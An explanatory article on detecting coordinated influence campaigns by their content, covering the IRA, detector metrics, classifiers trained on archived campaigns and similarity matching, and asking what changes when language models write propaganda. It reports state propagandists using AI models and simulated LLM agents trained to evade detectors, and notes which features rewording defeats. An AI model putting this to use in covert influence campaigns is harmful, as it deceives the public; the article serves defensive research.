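# Detecting coordinated influence campaigns by their content when AI models write the propaganda

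## What content-based detection looks for and what AI generation changes

An influence operation, or campaign, is an organised effort to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. On social media this usually means a set of accounts that pose as ordinary citizens, activist groups or local news outlets. Platforms and outside researchers look for these accounts in several ways. Content-based detection examines the text, links and images the accounts post, and how these relate to other people's posts. Researchers developed it on campaigns written by humans, but generative models now do some of that work. DiResta reported in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that Iranian state propagandists have used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two AI-assisted campaigns that the company disrupted.

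The usual example from before AI models wrote propaganda is Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), a troll farm in St Petersburg. A troll farm pays people to post through fake personas, and the IRA's personas posed as Americans before and during the 2016 US election. In *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), the Grand Jury for the District of Columbia alleged that the IRA had a management group and separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation, IT and finance. A unit sometimes called the "translator project" focused on the United States and had more than eighty staff by July 2016. Its writers, called "specialists", worked day and night shifts to suit American time zones and received lists of American holidays. Internal guidance covered how many accounts to run, what mix of text, graphics and video to post, and which auxiliary accounts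 should promote a main account through links and reposts.

Former employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) described their working day to journalists, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gathered their accounts in its report on Russian interference. One writer's quota per shift was five political posts, ten nonpolitical posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Every morning, staff received "technical tasks", each with a news line, some background and the conclusion that commenters should reach. Writers chose their own wording, and the IRA penalised those it caught copying earlier posts.

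In *Troll Factories*, Warren and Linvill sorted the IRA's Twitter accounts into five types: right troll, left troll, news feed, hashtag gamer and fearmonger. The IRA used accounts of the same type consistently, but behaviour differed between types.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Facebook introduced the term in 2018 while acting against the IRA, and a 2019 version of its definition added that fake accounts had to be central to the operation. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues surveyed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2026) and found that most academic studies still use the first definition. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) reported that Facebook had taken down more than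 50 networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour within a year.

The rule in Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy covers only operations that centre on false identities and whose operators try to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the policy "agnostic of content or ideology", so posting the same message never breaks the rule by itself. Matching posts can lead an investigator to a group of accounts, but someone still has to show that the accounts hide who runs them.

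Coordination alone is not enough either. In June 2020 teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then cancel, which left an embarrassing number of empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted on this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users.

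Coordination is different from automation, though people often confuse them. The IRA's specialists were human, and some bots openly identify themselves as bots and do harmless jobs. A campaign can also spread accurate information and lie only about itself. The IRA's news feed accounts mostly posed as American local news aggregators and linked to legitimate regional news, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. Conversely, a person who believes a false story and shares it is merely mistaken.

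Machine authorship is also a separate matter. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint about parking posts machine-written text without coordinating with anyone. In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case that they call cyborg propaganda. An organiser sends a directive through an app, a model writes a different caption for each participant, and real, verified people post the captions on their own accounts. The posts are coordinated and machine-written, but the identities are genuine, so a definition that depends on false identities fits them badly.

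### Content, behaviour and networks

Mannocci and colleagues represent every action on a platform as ⟨type, target, content, timestamp⟩. The type might be posting, reposting or following. The target is the other user the action affects, if any. The content is the post itself, including any text, images, links and hashtags.

Content signals come from what accounts post, such as forty accounts sharing the same obscure link. Behavioural signals come from when and how accounts act, regardless of what they say, such as the same forty accounts all becoming active within ten seconds of each other or going quiet at the same hours. Network signals come from who follows, reposts or replies to whom. These categories overlap in practice, since two accounts that repost the same message share both content and a tie to its author. Outsiders can see all three kinds of signal. As Mannocci and colleagues note,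 a campaign can hide its members' identity and intent far more easily than their actions, which is why most detection methods begin with the actions.

### The argument that AI removes the signal

The argument against content-based detection is that generative models remove the signal it relies on. A campaign has few goals and limited staff, so its posts repeat, and the repetition stands out against ordinary posts. A generative model can vary the posts with almost no effort, so the repetition would disappear.

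Kunst and colleagues argue that campaigns used to have to choose between scale and stealth, because posting in volume required rigid templates that left traces such as identical tweets. Now, they say, a model can reword a central message thousands of times at almost no cost. Their paper is conceptual and draws on marketing material, leaked company documents and press investigations rather than a test of detectors, so it is better evidence that the tools exist than that detection fails.

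The claim about few goals and limited staff fits the IRA up to a point. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia alleged that in February 2016 managers circulated an outline of themes with an instruction to criticise Hillary Clinton and the other candidates, except Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. In September an internal review criticised the specialist running a Facebook group called "Secured Borders" for publishing too few posts against Clinton. Eighty writers under orders like these will converge more on the point than on the phrasing, given the penalties for copying. Kunst and colleagues mention China's "50 cent party", commenters who post in the government's favour, as an earlier case of paraphrasing under central direction. Campaigns could vary their wording long before language models, but they had to pay people to do it.

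Whether repetition stands out depends on how repetitive ordinary posting is, and fans of a singer, for example, post near-identical messages all day. Researchers describe "unexpected" or "exceptional" similarity between users, or a surprising lack of independence, but Mannocci and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed statistical baseline for how much similarity to expect without a campaign.

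One partial remedy is to measure a campaign's habits against everyone else's. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* does this for web domains, with a ratio for each domain *i*:

γᵢ = (domain *i*'s share of the campaign's links) ÷ (domain *i*'s share of baseline users' links)

Suppose a website receives 2% of a campaign's links and 0.1% of the links that ordinary users post. Then γ, the ratio of these shares, is 20, and a link to the site is a strong clue of campaign activity. A newspaper that both groups cite at the same rate has a γ of 1, however often the campaign cites it. The ratio depends on which ordinary users researchers choose for comparison. If they choose people who never discuss politics, committed partisans will look like operatives.

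### Same wording, same message, same producer

Posts can share their wording, their message or their producer's style, and any of these can disappear while the others remain. The argument that the signal disappears uses "repetition" to mean more than one of these, so its conclusion does not follow.

If two accounts post the invented claim "The town's new tram line is driving away shopkeepers' customers," their posts have surface overlap, meaning identical or nearly identical words, links, hashtags or image files. A simple comparison of character strings will find the match.

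Now a third account writes: "Fewer people have come into the shops since the trams started running." This sentence and the original contain twenty different words between them, and only "the" occurs in both. A fourth account posts in French: "La nouvelle ligne de tram fait perdre leurs clients aux commerçants." This post and the original also contain twenty different words, and only "tram" occurs in both. A program that divides the number of shared words by the number of different words would give each pair 0.05 out of 1, no more than it might give two posts on unrelated subjects.

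To connect these versions, a detector has to compare meaning. The common tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a text or image so that items with similar meaning or appearance lie close together. Semantic similarity between two posts is then usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are largely unrelated. A multilingual model should place both the reworded version and the French version near the original.

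The same is unfortunately true of a post by a baker on the tram route who writes that morning trade has halved since the trams came. Researchers call the baker's account organic, meaning that it is not part of the campaign they are looking for. A campaign's narrative, the claim or storyline it wants its audience to accept, generally has some honest believers. The closer a campaign stays to what real people already think, the less a shared message helps distinguish its accounts from organic ones.

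An unusual message reveals much more than an ordinary one. In the interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University describe a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. It invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his family, including a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. People had not been using the word "Cartier" in connection with Zelenskyy before, but they had to use it to pass the story on, so the researchers could track its spread with little more than word counts. For each story, they measured the share of posts about Zelenskyy that contained the telltale word before and after the story appeared. Across 11 stories, an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X in the following week was about the invented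 story.

Rewording cannot hide a message like that. But the count includes everyone who believed the story and repeated it, so it tracks the narrative rather than the accounts the operators control. The tram claim also has no distinctive word like "Cartier", because local people were already using every word in it.

Style can persist when wording and message have both changed. Whoever wrote the tram post may complain about school meals the next day, and the two posts will share only habits such as sentence length, punctuation and favourite openings. This matters for detecting a campaign that argues several sides at once, such as the IRA's, whose right trolls and left trolls had very little of their message in common.

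AI generation could make a campaign's style more uniform or less. A troll farm has dozens of writers, each with their own habits. If one model under one set of instructions writes for every persona, the posts may no longer share wording but may start to share a style. Kunst and colleagues instead expect models to imitate the voice of each person who posts, though they also note research suggesting otherwise.

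An AI model cannot give the sponsor more goals. If the sponsor wants the town to turn against the tram, a good share of the posts must oppose the tram, whatever their wording or language. The premise that models make variation easy is strongest for wording. Only tests on actual posts can show whether it also holds for message and style.

### Scoring a detector

Such tests need ground truth, or certain knowledge of which accounts belong to a campaign, which is scarce. Researchers often rely on data that platforms released after exposing a campaign, and by 2020 there was enough of it to train classifiers on posts from known campaigns. But platforms do not always classify the same activity in the same way. Google and Twitter both classed Spamouflage, a propaganda effort against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, as an influence or information operation, while Reddit found low-quality, one-sided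 content that did not break its rules.

Once the accounts are labeled, scoring a detector takes only arithmetic. In a set of 10,000 accounts, for example, 100 might belong to a campaign and a detector might flag 278.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign accounts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Organic accounts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All accounts | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of campaign accounts that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of organic accounts that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign, here only 80 out of 278, or 29%. The other 198 flagged accounts are organic.

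F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.42. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. A detector therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everyone.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how rare the campaign is. If the same detector is run on 100 campaign accounts and only 100 organic ones, it still catches 80 campaign accounts and, at a 2% false-positive rate, wrongly flags 2 organic ones. Precision rises to 98% and F1 to 0.88, although the detector is no better than before. Mannocci and colleagues note that some studies build balanced datasets like this, but on a real platform organic accounts vastly outnumber campaign accounts.

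All these figures also depend on a cut-off, since most detectors give each account a score and someone decides how high a score counts as a flag. AUC avoids that choice by measuring the chance that the detector scores a random campaign account above a random organic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two campaign accounts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three organic accounts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the campaign account scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because the mix of campaign and organic accounts in the sample does not by itself change it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how many innocent people a platform would accuse.

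## Training a classifier on posts from known campaigns

Once a platform has exposed a campaign, researchers can use the campaign's posts to train a program called a classifier. They label posts from the exposed accounts as campaign posts and posts from other accounts as organic. The classifier finds combinations of features that separate the two groups and can then score posts that weren't in the training data. This is called supervised detection because people supply the labels. Other methods look for matching posts and need no labels.

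### Choosing the examples

Most of the labelled posts come from Twitter, which for several years published the posts of state-linked accounts it had removed. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) reports that this archive contains more than 141 datasets, with posts from 2008 to 2021 by operators in 21 countries. The labels apply to accounts, not individual posts. Seckin, Pote and colleagues point out in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) that the archive holds each account's whole timeline, including posts that weren't part of the campaign. If operators hijacked a real person's account, the archive also includes the owner's earlier personal posts, and a classifier may learn from them as if they were propaganda.

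Finding a comparison group is harder, because nobody publishes a list of accounts known to be organic. A classifier trained against random accounts, the easy choice, can mistake committed partisans for operatives. *TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021), which trained on 335 known troll accounts on Reddit, drew its comparison accounts from a filtered pool. If it had used accounts from Reddit at large, the classifier would probably have learned to flag anyone who had ever interacted with a troll. *MetaTroll* (2023) took half its comparison users at random and half from people who had used the campaign's hashtags.

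Seckin and colleagues chose comparison accounts by hashtag alone. For each of 26 Twitter campaigns, they looked for accounts that had used one of the campaign's hashtags on the same day as a campaign account, then collected up to 100 posts per account from that day. This gave them more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts. The comparison accounts discuss the same subjects as the campaigns, but popular hashtags also attract spammers, whom the dataset labels as organic. A detector that correctly flags a ring of cryptocurrency spammers would therefore be scored as wrong. Another problem is that a campaign account's timeline can run for years, while a comparison account's usually covers a few days, so a poorly designed classifier could separate the groups by timeline length.

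Researchers then turn each post into numbers, such as its word count or whether it links to a news site. They train the classifier on posts from one period, such as March, and test it on posts from a later one, such as April. This is closer to a platform's task of classifying new posts with a classifier trained on older ones. Testing on a random tenth of the posts and training on the rest would be too easy, because posts from the same week discuss the same news and often come from the same accounts.

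### Four campaigns, month by month

Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues tested this approach in *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (2020) on four campaigns aimed at the United States: Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan activity on Twitter, and Russian activity on Reddit. The troll data covered about 8,000 accounts and 7.2 million posts from late 2015 to 2019 (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows*, 2020). For comparison, the team used random accounts and politically engaged ones, defined as those that followed at least five American politicians.

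The classifier classified each post separately, together with its link, and did not cover posts without links. The team reasoned that a campaign needs to share a lot of information to have any influence, so similar posts should keep appearing across platforms.

Some features describe the post itself: its word count, its emotional tone, when it appeared, and whether it links to a news website. The team counted timing as content, although it is a behavioural signal. Other features, which the team called "metacontent", describe how the post relates to what everyone else was posting at the time. One of these is whether the post links to one of the 25 political domains that trolls shared most.

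Metacontent can reveal that a post belongs to a campaign even when each part of the post looks normal. *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*, by Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues, explains that trolls and ordinary users both linked to local news, but trolls wanted to turn attention elsewhere. In 2016, a troll's post might link to a local story and mention Hillary Clinton, where an ordinary user would have mentioned the mayor.

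The team set five prediction tasks: telling campaign activity from normal activity, using a campaign's posts from one month to find its posts the next month, finding accounts the campaign had never used before, recognising activity from a different data release, and recognising trolls with data from a different platform. In almost all of the 463 tests, the classifier could tell campaign posts from ordinary ones. Most of the tests are monthly slices of the same four campaigns, so they are good evidence that the method kept working over time but weaker evidence about campaigns run by anyone else.

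Venezuelan trolls were the easiest to detect because they only retweeted certain people and topics, while Russian trolls were the hardest. In early 2016, Russian trolls often linked to far-right sites in posts that didn't otherwise fit those links, and in early 2017 they linked to political websites in odd ways. They became harder to find over time, perhaps because they changed tactics after investigators exposed them, though they also seem to have posted less in 2018. The classifier was less accurate the further ahead it had to predict.

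In *Automatic Detection of Influential Actors in Disinformation Networks*, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe a classifier that scores whole accounts. It reached 96% precision and 79% recall on data with about 3,150 known campaign accounts and 15,000 others. If the test kept that mix, it wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the other accounts. But Twitter had 330 million active users and had published about 50,000 campaign accounts. With the same error rates, a classifier run on all of Twitter would catch about 40,000 of those campaign accounts and wrongly flag more than two million others. Smith and colleagues searched a much smaller pool, the few thousand accounts spreading particular stories about the 2017 French election.

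### Why mass-produced posts stand out

Alizadeh and colleagues think campaign posts are recognisable because of how campaigns produce them. A campaign that wants influence can either say something new, which is easy to spot, or post large amounts of what people are already saying. Posting in volume takes many relatively low-skilled workers, often foreigners who need training in what a normal post looks like. Their managers probably judge them against standard targets. Both the training and the targets make the posts more uniform.

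The Internet Research Agency's quotas and daily task sheets fit this account well, but the tests show only that the posts differed from ordinary ones, not why. The Venezuelan trolls were the easiest to catch, but their choice of retweets exposed them, and retweeting involves no writing.

The researchers give two caveats. The classifier can be trained only if someone has already identified recent activity by the campaign. The features that reveal a campaign also change over time and differ between campaigns, so there is no fixed list of features to look for.

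Later work suggests that the training posts must be very recent. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a detector on the text, timing and spread of posts from Twitter campaigns of 2018 to 2020. It scored an F1 of 0.74 on campaigns from 2021. When they left 2020 out of the training data, the score on the same test fell to 0.55. Half the accounts in these tests belonged to campaigns, so guessing at random would score about 0.5.

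### Moving to another state's campaign

Tian and Rizoiu also trained detectors on one state's campaigns and tested them on another's. The detectors averaged an F1 of 0.84 to 0.92 on the state they were trained on, but 0.52 to 0.55 on a different state, which is barely better than guessing. The campaigns were archived from before 2022, and their operators were not responding to the detectors. Most of what the detectors had learned was specific to one actor, so it was of little use against another even when the operators were not using AI.

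*Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, the source of the γ ratio for web domains, found much better transfer. The researchers used 10,737 campaign accounts from Russia, China and Iran and 9,793 other accounts. They kept only domains that made up at least about twice as large a share of other users' links as of the campaign's, so that the classifier could not just memorise the campaign's own websites. They built a graph connecting accounts that posted the same link within 100 minutes of each other, and trained a neural network on the domains and each account's position in the graph.

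The table gives the network's F1 on a later campaign from each state after training either on an earlier campaign from the same state or only on campaigns from the other two states.

| Tested on | Trained on the same state | Trained on the other two states |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| China | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Iran | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The network did about as well when trained on campaigns from other countries as when trained on an earlier campaign from the same country. For China, it did slightly better with the other countries' data, possibly because the earlier Chinese campaign supplied only 377 accounts for training, while Russia and Iran together supplied 4,826. Logistic regression, a simpler method, transferred less well between countries, and its combined F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.77.

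The most likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that their classifiers used different kinds of data. The graph-learning study did not use the text or images of posts, and its measure of feature importance gave the graph roughly ten times the weight of the domains. Tian and Rizoiu's comparison of published detectors supports this explanation. On a state absent from the training data, a text-only classifier scored 0.52, a detector based on similarities in behaviour between accounts scored 0.70, and one that combined network and language information scored 0.79.

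The good results also come from accounts that suit the method. The graph-learning study kept only accounts that had shared at least 200 links, at least ten of them in common with other accounts. This filter would have excluded a campaign that rarely posts links.

Two campaigns from the same country can differ widely. Tian and Rizoiu tested a detector trained on twelve campaigns, with its false-positive rate set to 10%. It caught 90% of the Internet Research Agency accounts in Twitter's 2018 release, but only 42% of accounts linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The GRU accounts sent 87% of their tweets through Twitter's website or web app, while other operations often used scheduling tools. Only 14% of the GRU accounts' tweets were retweets, and their most-liked posts were original dispatches, including one from southern Idlib in Syria.

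### What changes when a model writes the posts

A language model can change some of these features but not others. Nobody seems to have tested each feature family separately on AI-written campaign posts, so most of what we can say about them is inference.

Features of the text are the most vulnerable to AI-written propaganda, because a model can vary length, tone, spelling and phrasing from post to post. The detector in *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) was trained on 70 known trolls who commented on Korean news, and one of its five most influential features was how much a user repeated their own comments. A model that wrote each comment afresh would remove this clue, but it would not change another of the five, how often a user followed known trolls.

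Links should hold up better. If a campaign exists to send readers to a particular website, its posts still have to link there, even if a model writes a thousand different introductions to the link. The operator can set up new websites, but could already do that before language models existed.

If staff ask a model for text and post it themselves, posting times will still follow their shifts. If the operator also gives the model control of the accounts, the model can choose when to post, and timing becomes as easy to vary as wording.

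Metacontent falls somewhere in between. The odd pairing of a local news story with Hillary Clinton came from what the campaign wanted to talk about. A model given the same instructions would probably produce the same pairing in better English. It might avoid the pairing if the operator let it choose whom to mention, but the campaign would then lose some control over its message.

An account's habits outside its English posts may also reveal that it belongs to a campaign. Smith and colleagues started with almost 1.9 million single words and two-word phrases as possible features, but the most important features in their classifier were the account's behaviour and how often it used languages other than English or French, rather than anything related to topic. Even if an AI model writes an account's new posts in perfect French, the Russian posts already in the account's history stay the same.

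Katyal (2026) measured part of this in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, though for bots rather than campaigns. One classifier used only the text of each account's biography and a single tweet, and another used features such as the account's age and follower count. Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to bring simple counts, such as the number of links and hashtags, closer to those in human tweets. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. When Katyal altered the feature values directly to imitate a much more thorough rewrite, the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

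The account-history classifier's performance barely changed, which was inevitable because editing a tweet does not alter the age of the account. The dataset also made it easy to classify accounts by their history, since 46% of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. The test did not use a language model. The edits left phrasing and vocabulary unchanged, so the smaller fall probably understates how much a model could reduce performance. The larger fall shows what would happen if a model could make every text feature look human.

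Tian and Rizoiu come closest to testing a trained text classifier on AI-written campaign posts. They built agents, which are simulated accounts that start from the posting habits of real campaigns. Each agent chooses whether to post or retweet, the emotion of the post, and how long to wait, and a language model writes the text. The agents then train against a detector that also keeps learning. A text-only classifier trained on archived campaigns scored 0.88 on accounts from those same campaigns. It scored 0.59 against agents that had first learned to attract engagement, 0.41 against agents that started as plain imitations of real accounts, and 0.26 against agents that had first practised on another detector.

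These scores are very low, but AI wording may not be the main cause. The same classifier scored only 0.52 on real campaigns by an unfamiliar state, and 0.44 on that state's later campaigns. The agents changed their emotional tone and their mix of posts and retweets as well as their wording. The agents that sought engagement were the easiest to detect because they adopted the rapid, emotional retweeting seen in archived campaigns.

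*TeleTwin* (2026) reports that in an earlier simulation, BotSim, bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a botnet run by a language model. *DACTYL* (2025) includes tweets that language models wrote to imitate troll tweets, but its labels record whether a human or an AI wrote each text. A classifier trained on it would therefore learn to recognise machine writing, which honest users also post.

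No published study appears to have measured how much worse a classifier like Alizadeh and colleagues' performs when an AI model rewrites the campaign's posts and the links, timing and accounts stay the same. None appears to have retrained such a classifier on posts from a real AI-written campaign, either.

### The shortage of new labels

The main obstacle to the second kind of study is a lack of data. *God says we are right!* (2026) reports that Twitter stopped releasing data on state-linked accounts in 2022. Seckin and colleagues add that after Twitter shut down its old data service for researchers, collecting new posts became prohibitively expensive, which also makes it hard to build a new comparison group.

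Researchers have therefore kept using the old releases. *X-Troll* (2025) trained on two Russian campaigns and a Chinese one from Twitter's archive, and the newest campaign in Tian and Rizoiu's data dates from February 2021. Human troll farms and older kinds of automation produced nearly all of this material, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The data's age would be a problem even if operators had never used a language model. A one-year gap badly hurt Tian and Rizoiu's detector, and the archive is now about five years out of date.

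The archive also contains only campaigns that Twitter caught. If some operators were better at hiding, their accounts are missing from the positive examples and may be mislabeled as organic in the comparison group.

A few newer examples exist. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) introduces a corpus of French articles attributed to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the Cartier story, and presents evidence that a language model helped write them. But these are imitation news articles, and a classifier trained on them might not recognise a two-line reply on X.

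*MetaTroll* needs fewer labels because it learns from many old campaigns and then adapts to a new one with a handful of examples. In Tian and Rizoiu's comparison, it scored 0.65 on an unfamiliar state, against 0.52 for the ordinary text-only classifier. Someone still has to find the first few accounts in the new campaign.

Tian and Rizoiu instead made their own training examples. They trained a detector against their simulated agents, from the easiest to catch to the hardest. On real campaigns by states it had never seen, this detector scored 0.81, while the same kind of detector trained only on the archive scored 0.62. The AI-written text contributed little to the improvement, since removing the detector's text features changed its main scores by at most two percentage points.

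## Linking accounts that post the same text or the same message

A classifier needs training posts from the campaign it is meant to detect, or at least from a similar one. Researchers without such posts can compare accounts with each other. Two accounts that keep posting the same things are suspicious even if nobody has seen their campaign before.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method that many later studies follow. They assume that ordinary users act more or less independently, so a "surprising lack of independence" is evidence of coordination. The method has four steps:

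1. Choose a trace, which is anything that coordinated accounts might have in common, such as links, phrases or posting times.
2. Connect each account to the items it has used, for example every link it has posted.
3. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is, link similar accounts to each other, and keep only the unusually strong links.
4. Read off the clusters, meaning the groups of accounts that are still linked.

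One case study linked accounts by their retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. The researchers left out accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because a few retweets in common are weak evidence of coordination. They gave less weight to popular tweets, measured the similarity between accounts and kept the strongest 0.5% of links. The resulting clusters included one that retweeted messages in favour of the White Helmets and another that retweeted messages against them.

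The method finds any kind of coordination, including open activism, whether by people or bots. In two of the three case studies where the team could estimate automation, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. The team therefore recommends reading a cluster's posts before deciding what the cluster is.

When the trace is text, the results depend heavily on what counts as a match.

### Identical text

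The simplest rule is that two posts match if they contain exactly the same words. Copies often differ in their emoji, spacing or links, so an analyst must first remove these small differences. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues did this in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), a study of Chinese-language accounts whose posts X had classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026. The most common wording then accounted for about 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 had matched exactly beforehand.

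They counted a text as coordinated if more than three accounts had posted it and at least one of them had posted it more than three times. They counted an account as coordinated if such texts made up at least half of its posts. By this test, 734,173 accounts were coordinated, or 69% of the Chinese-language accounts they studied. X later suspended 97% of these, compared with 22% of a sample of the others. This supports the method but doesn't prove it, since X does not publish its reasons and may have been looking for copied text too. Most of the posts were not political, so the study shows that spammers still copy text on a huge scale but doesn't show whether influence operations do.

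Changing one word breaks an exact match, and translation changes nearly every word. In *TeleTwin*'s tests, identical-text matching did no better than chance after a language model reworded each post.

### Shared links and hashtags

Shared links can connect accounts even when their posts are reworded or translated, as long as every version points to the same page. Researchers can compare full addresses or only domains. Comparing domains also catches accounts that promote different articles on one website, but it groups together people who simply read the same newspaper. Pacheco and colleagues warn that share buttons on news websites can produce identical messages from unrelated people. Comparing links also cannot detect a campaign that posts none.

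Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to paraphrase their posts with a language model such as GPT-2, but guessed that the paraphrases would keep the same hashtags, because a campaign uses hashtags to reach a particular audience. To test this, they took tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections and linked accounts that had used the same five or more hashtags in the same order on the same day.

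The largest group on one day had 404 accounts tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at Donald Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The researchers cite it as an example of software that posts paraphrased text for its users. The hashtags linked these accounts, but the users had presumably signed up for the app, so this may have been a protest by real people. Hashtags are also less likely than links to stay the same in translation, since a campaign may need different ones to reach speakers of another language.

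### Shared words

To match posts that have only some words in common, researchers often turn each post into a list of word weights and calculate the cosine between the lists. The usual weighting is called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

weight = (times the word occurs in the post) × log(number of posts ÷ number of posts containing the word)

In a collection of 10,000 posts, a word that appears in 5,000 of them gets a weight of log 2, or 0.69, each time it occurs. A word that appears in only ten posts gets log 1,000, or 6.9. The cosine multiplies the word's weights in the two posts, so sharing the rare word counts about a hundred times as much as sharing the common one.

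Small edits barely change the similarity between two posts, but a thorough rewrite lowers it considerably. The invented post about the tram driving away customers and its reworded version shared only the word "the", which has almost no weight, so their similarity would be close to zero. A distinctive name can still connect reworded posts, as "Cartier" did for the stories about Zelenskyy. A post and its translation share little except names and the occasional word, such as "tram", that both languages use.

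*TeleTwin* applies this measure to single words and two-word phrases, and treats two posts as near-duplicates if their cosine is at least 0.6. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared accounts rather than individual posts. They removed common words, links and hashtags, dropped any post with fewer than four words left, and gave each account a single list of word weights. Two accounts that keep using the same unusual words can score high on this measure without posting the same sentence.

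### Shared meaning

Multilingual embeddings can match posts that share no words, so they should still match messages that have been reworded or translated. *TeleTwin* and *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026), which compares campaigns from before and after generative AI, use the same multilingual model.

It is difficult to decide how similar two posts must be to count as a match. *TeleTwin* requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, while *Amplification to Synthesis* uses 0.82 to allow for paraphrases.

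A much lower cut-off could make the measure useless. *Rewrite the News* (2026), a study of how news agencies reuse each other's articles, tested its similarity measure on 1,000 pairs of texts. The average score was above 0.7 both for paraphrases and for pairs that weren't paraphrases. Many of the latter covered the same subject but made different points. A campaign detector has the same problem with a post that repeats a claim to deny it.

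People can also write alike because they share a specialism. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) applied the same multilingual model to posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Posts in r/CredibleDefense, a Reddit forum for military analysis, were on average more similar to each other than posts within any of the Telegram channels on the same topics. The researchers attribute this to the forum's specialist vocabulary and see no sign of coordination.

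Their results also suggest that the model doesn't fully remove differences between languages. Posts by Rybar, a pro-Russian channel that writes in Russian, had an average similarity of only 0.14–0.18 with posts by English-language channels, while the closest pair of English-language channels reached 0.31. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to language, but the channels also covered different subjects. A fairer test would compare posts with their own translations.

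### Shared claims

Before comparing posts, analysts can also use a language model to reduce each one to the claim it makes. For instance, the model might turn every version of the tram post, including the French one, into "The new tram is hurting local shops."

Gerard, Blas and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Narrative Prediction*, used Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model, to extract the claims from 5.7 million posts about the 2024 US election on X, TikTok, Truth Social and Telegram. One false story, that the US disaster agency FEMA was blocking volunteers after Hurricane Helene, appeared on X as a short line with hashtags and on TikTok as a hesitant spoken remark. Two people checked 200 of the extracted claims and found that 91.5% kept the meaning of the original post.

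The team also trained a classifier to guess which of the four platforms a text came from. It was right 67% of the time with the original posts but only 26% with the extracted claims, where random guessing would give 25%. Extraction had removed almost all the platform-specific features of the wording.

Gerard and colleagues built a network of accounts by sorting posts into narratives and comparing which narratives each account had posted about, giving less weight to those that everyone was discussing. Two accounts can be close neighbours in this network without sharing a phrase, a link or even a platform. Their operators may read the same news, have the same politics or work for the same campaign, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish these explanations. They used the network to predict where a narrative would appear next, which doesn't require knowing why people share it. They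 also cite earlier work that used such networks to detect coordination.

Rewording a post should have little effect on the claim a model extracts from it, unless the model misreads the post. The effect of translation depends on how well the model handles each language. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) describes a competition in which systems had to extract claims for fact-checkers from posts in 20 languages, with no training examples for seven of them.

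Claim extraction also discards details, such as the baker on the tram route, that could distinguish a campaign from people who agree with it. More abstract measures are harder to evade by rewording, but they also link more people who aren't part of a campaign.

### From matching posts to linked accounts

Once researchers have found matching posts, they need to decide how strongly to link the accounts behind them. Simply counting matches favours accounts that post a lot. In *TeleTwin*'s first tests on Telegram channels, raw counts ranked large organic channels above the campaign, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. *TeleTwin* therefore adjusts for how much each channel posts:

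w = c ÷ √(n₁ × n₂)

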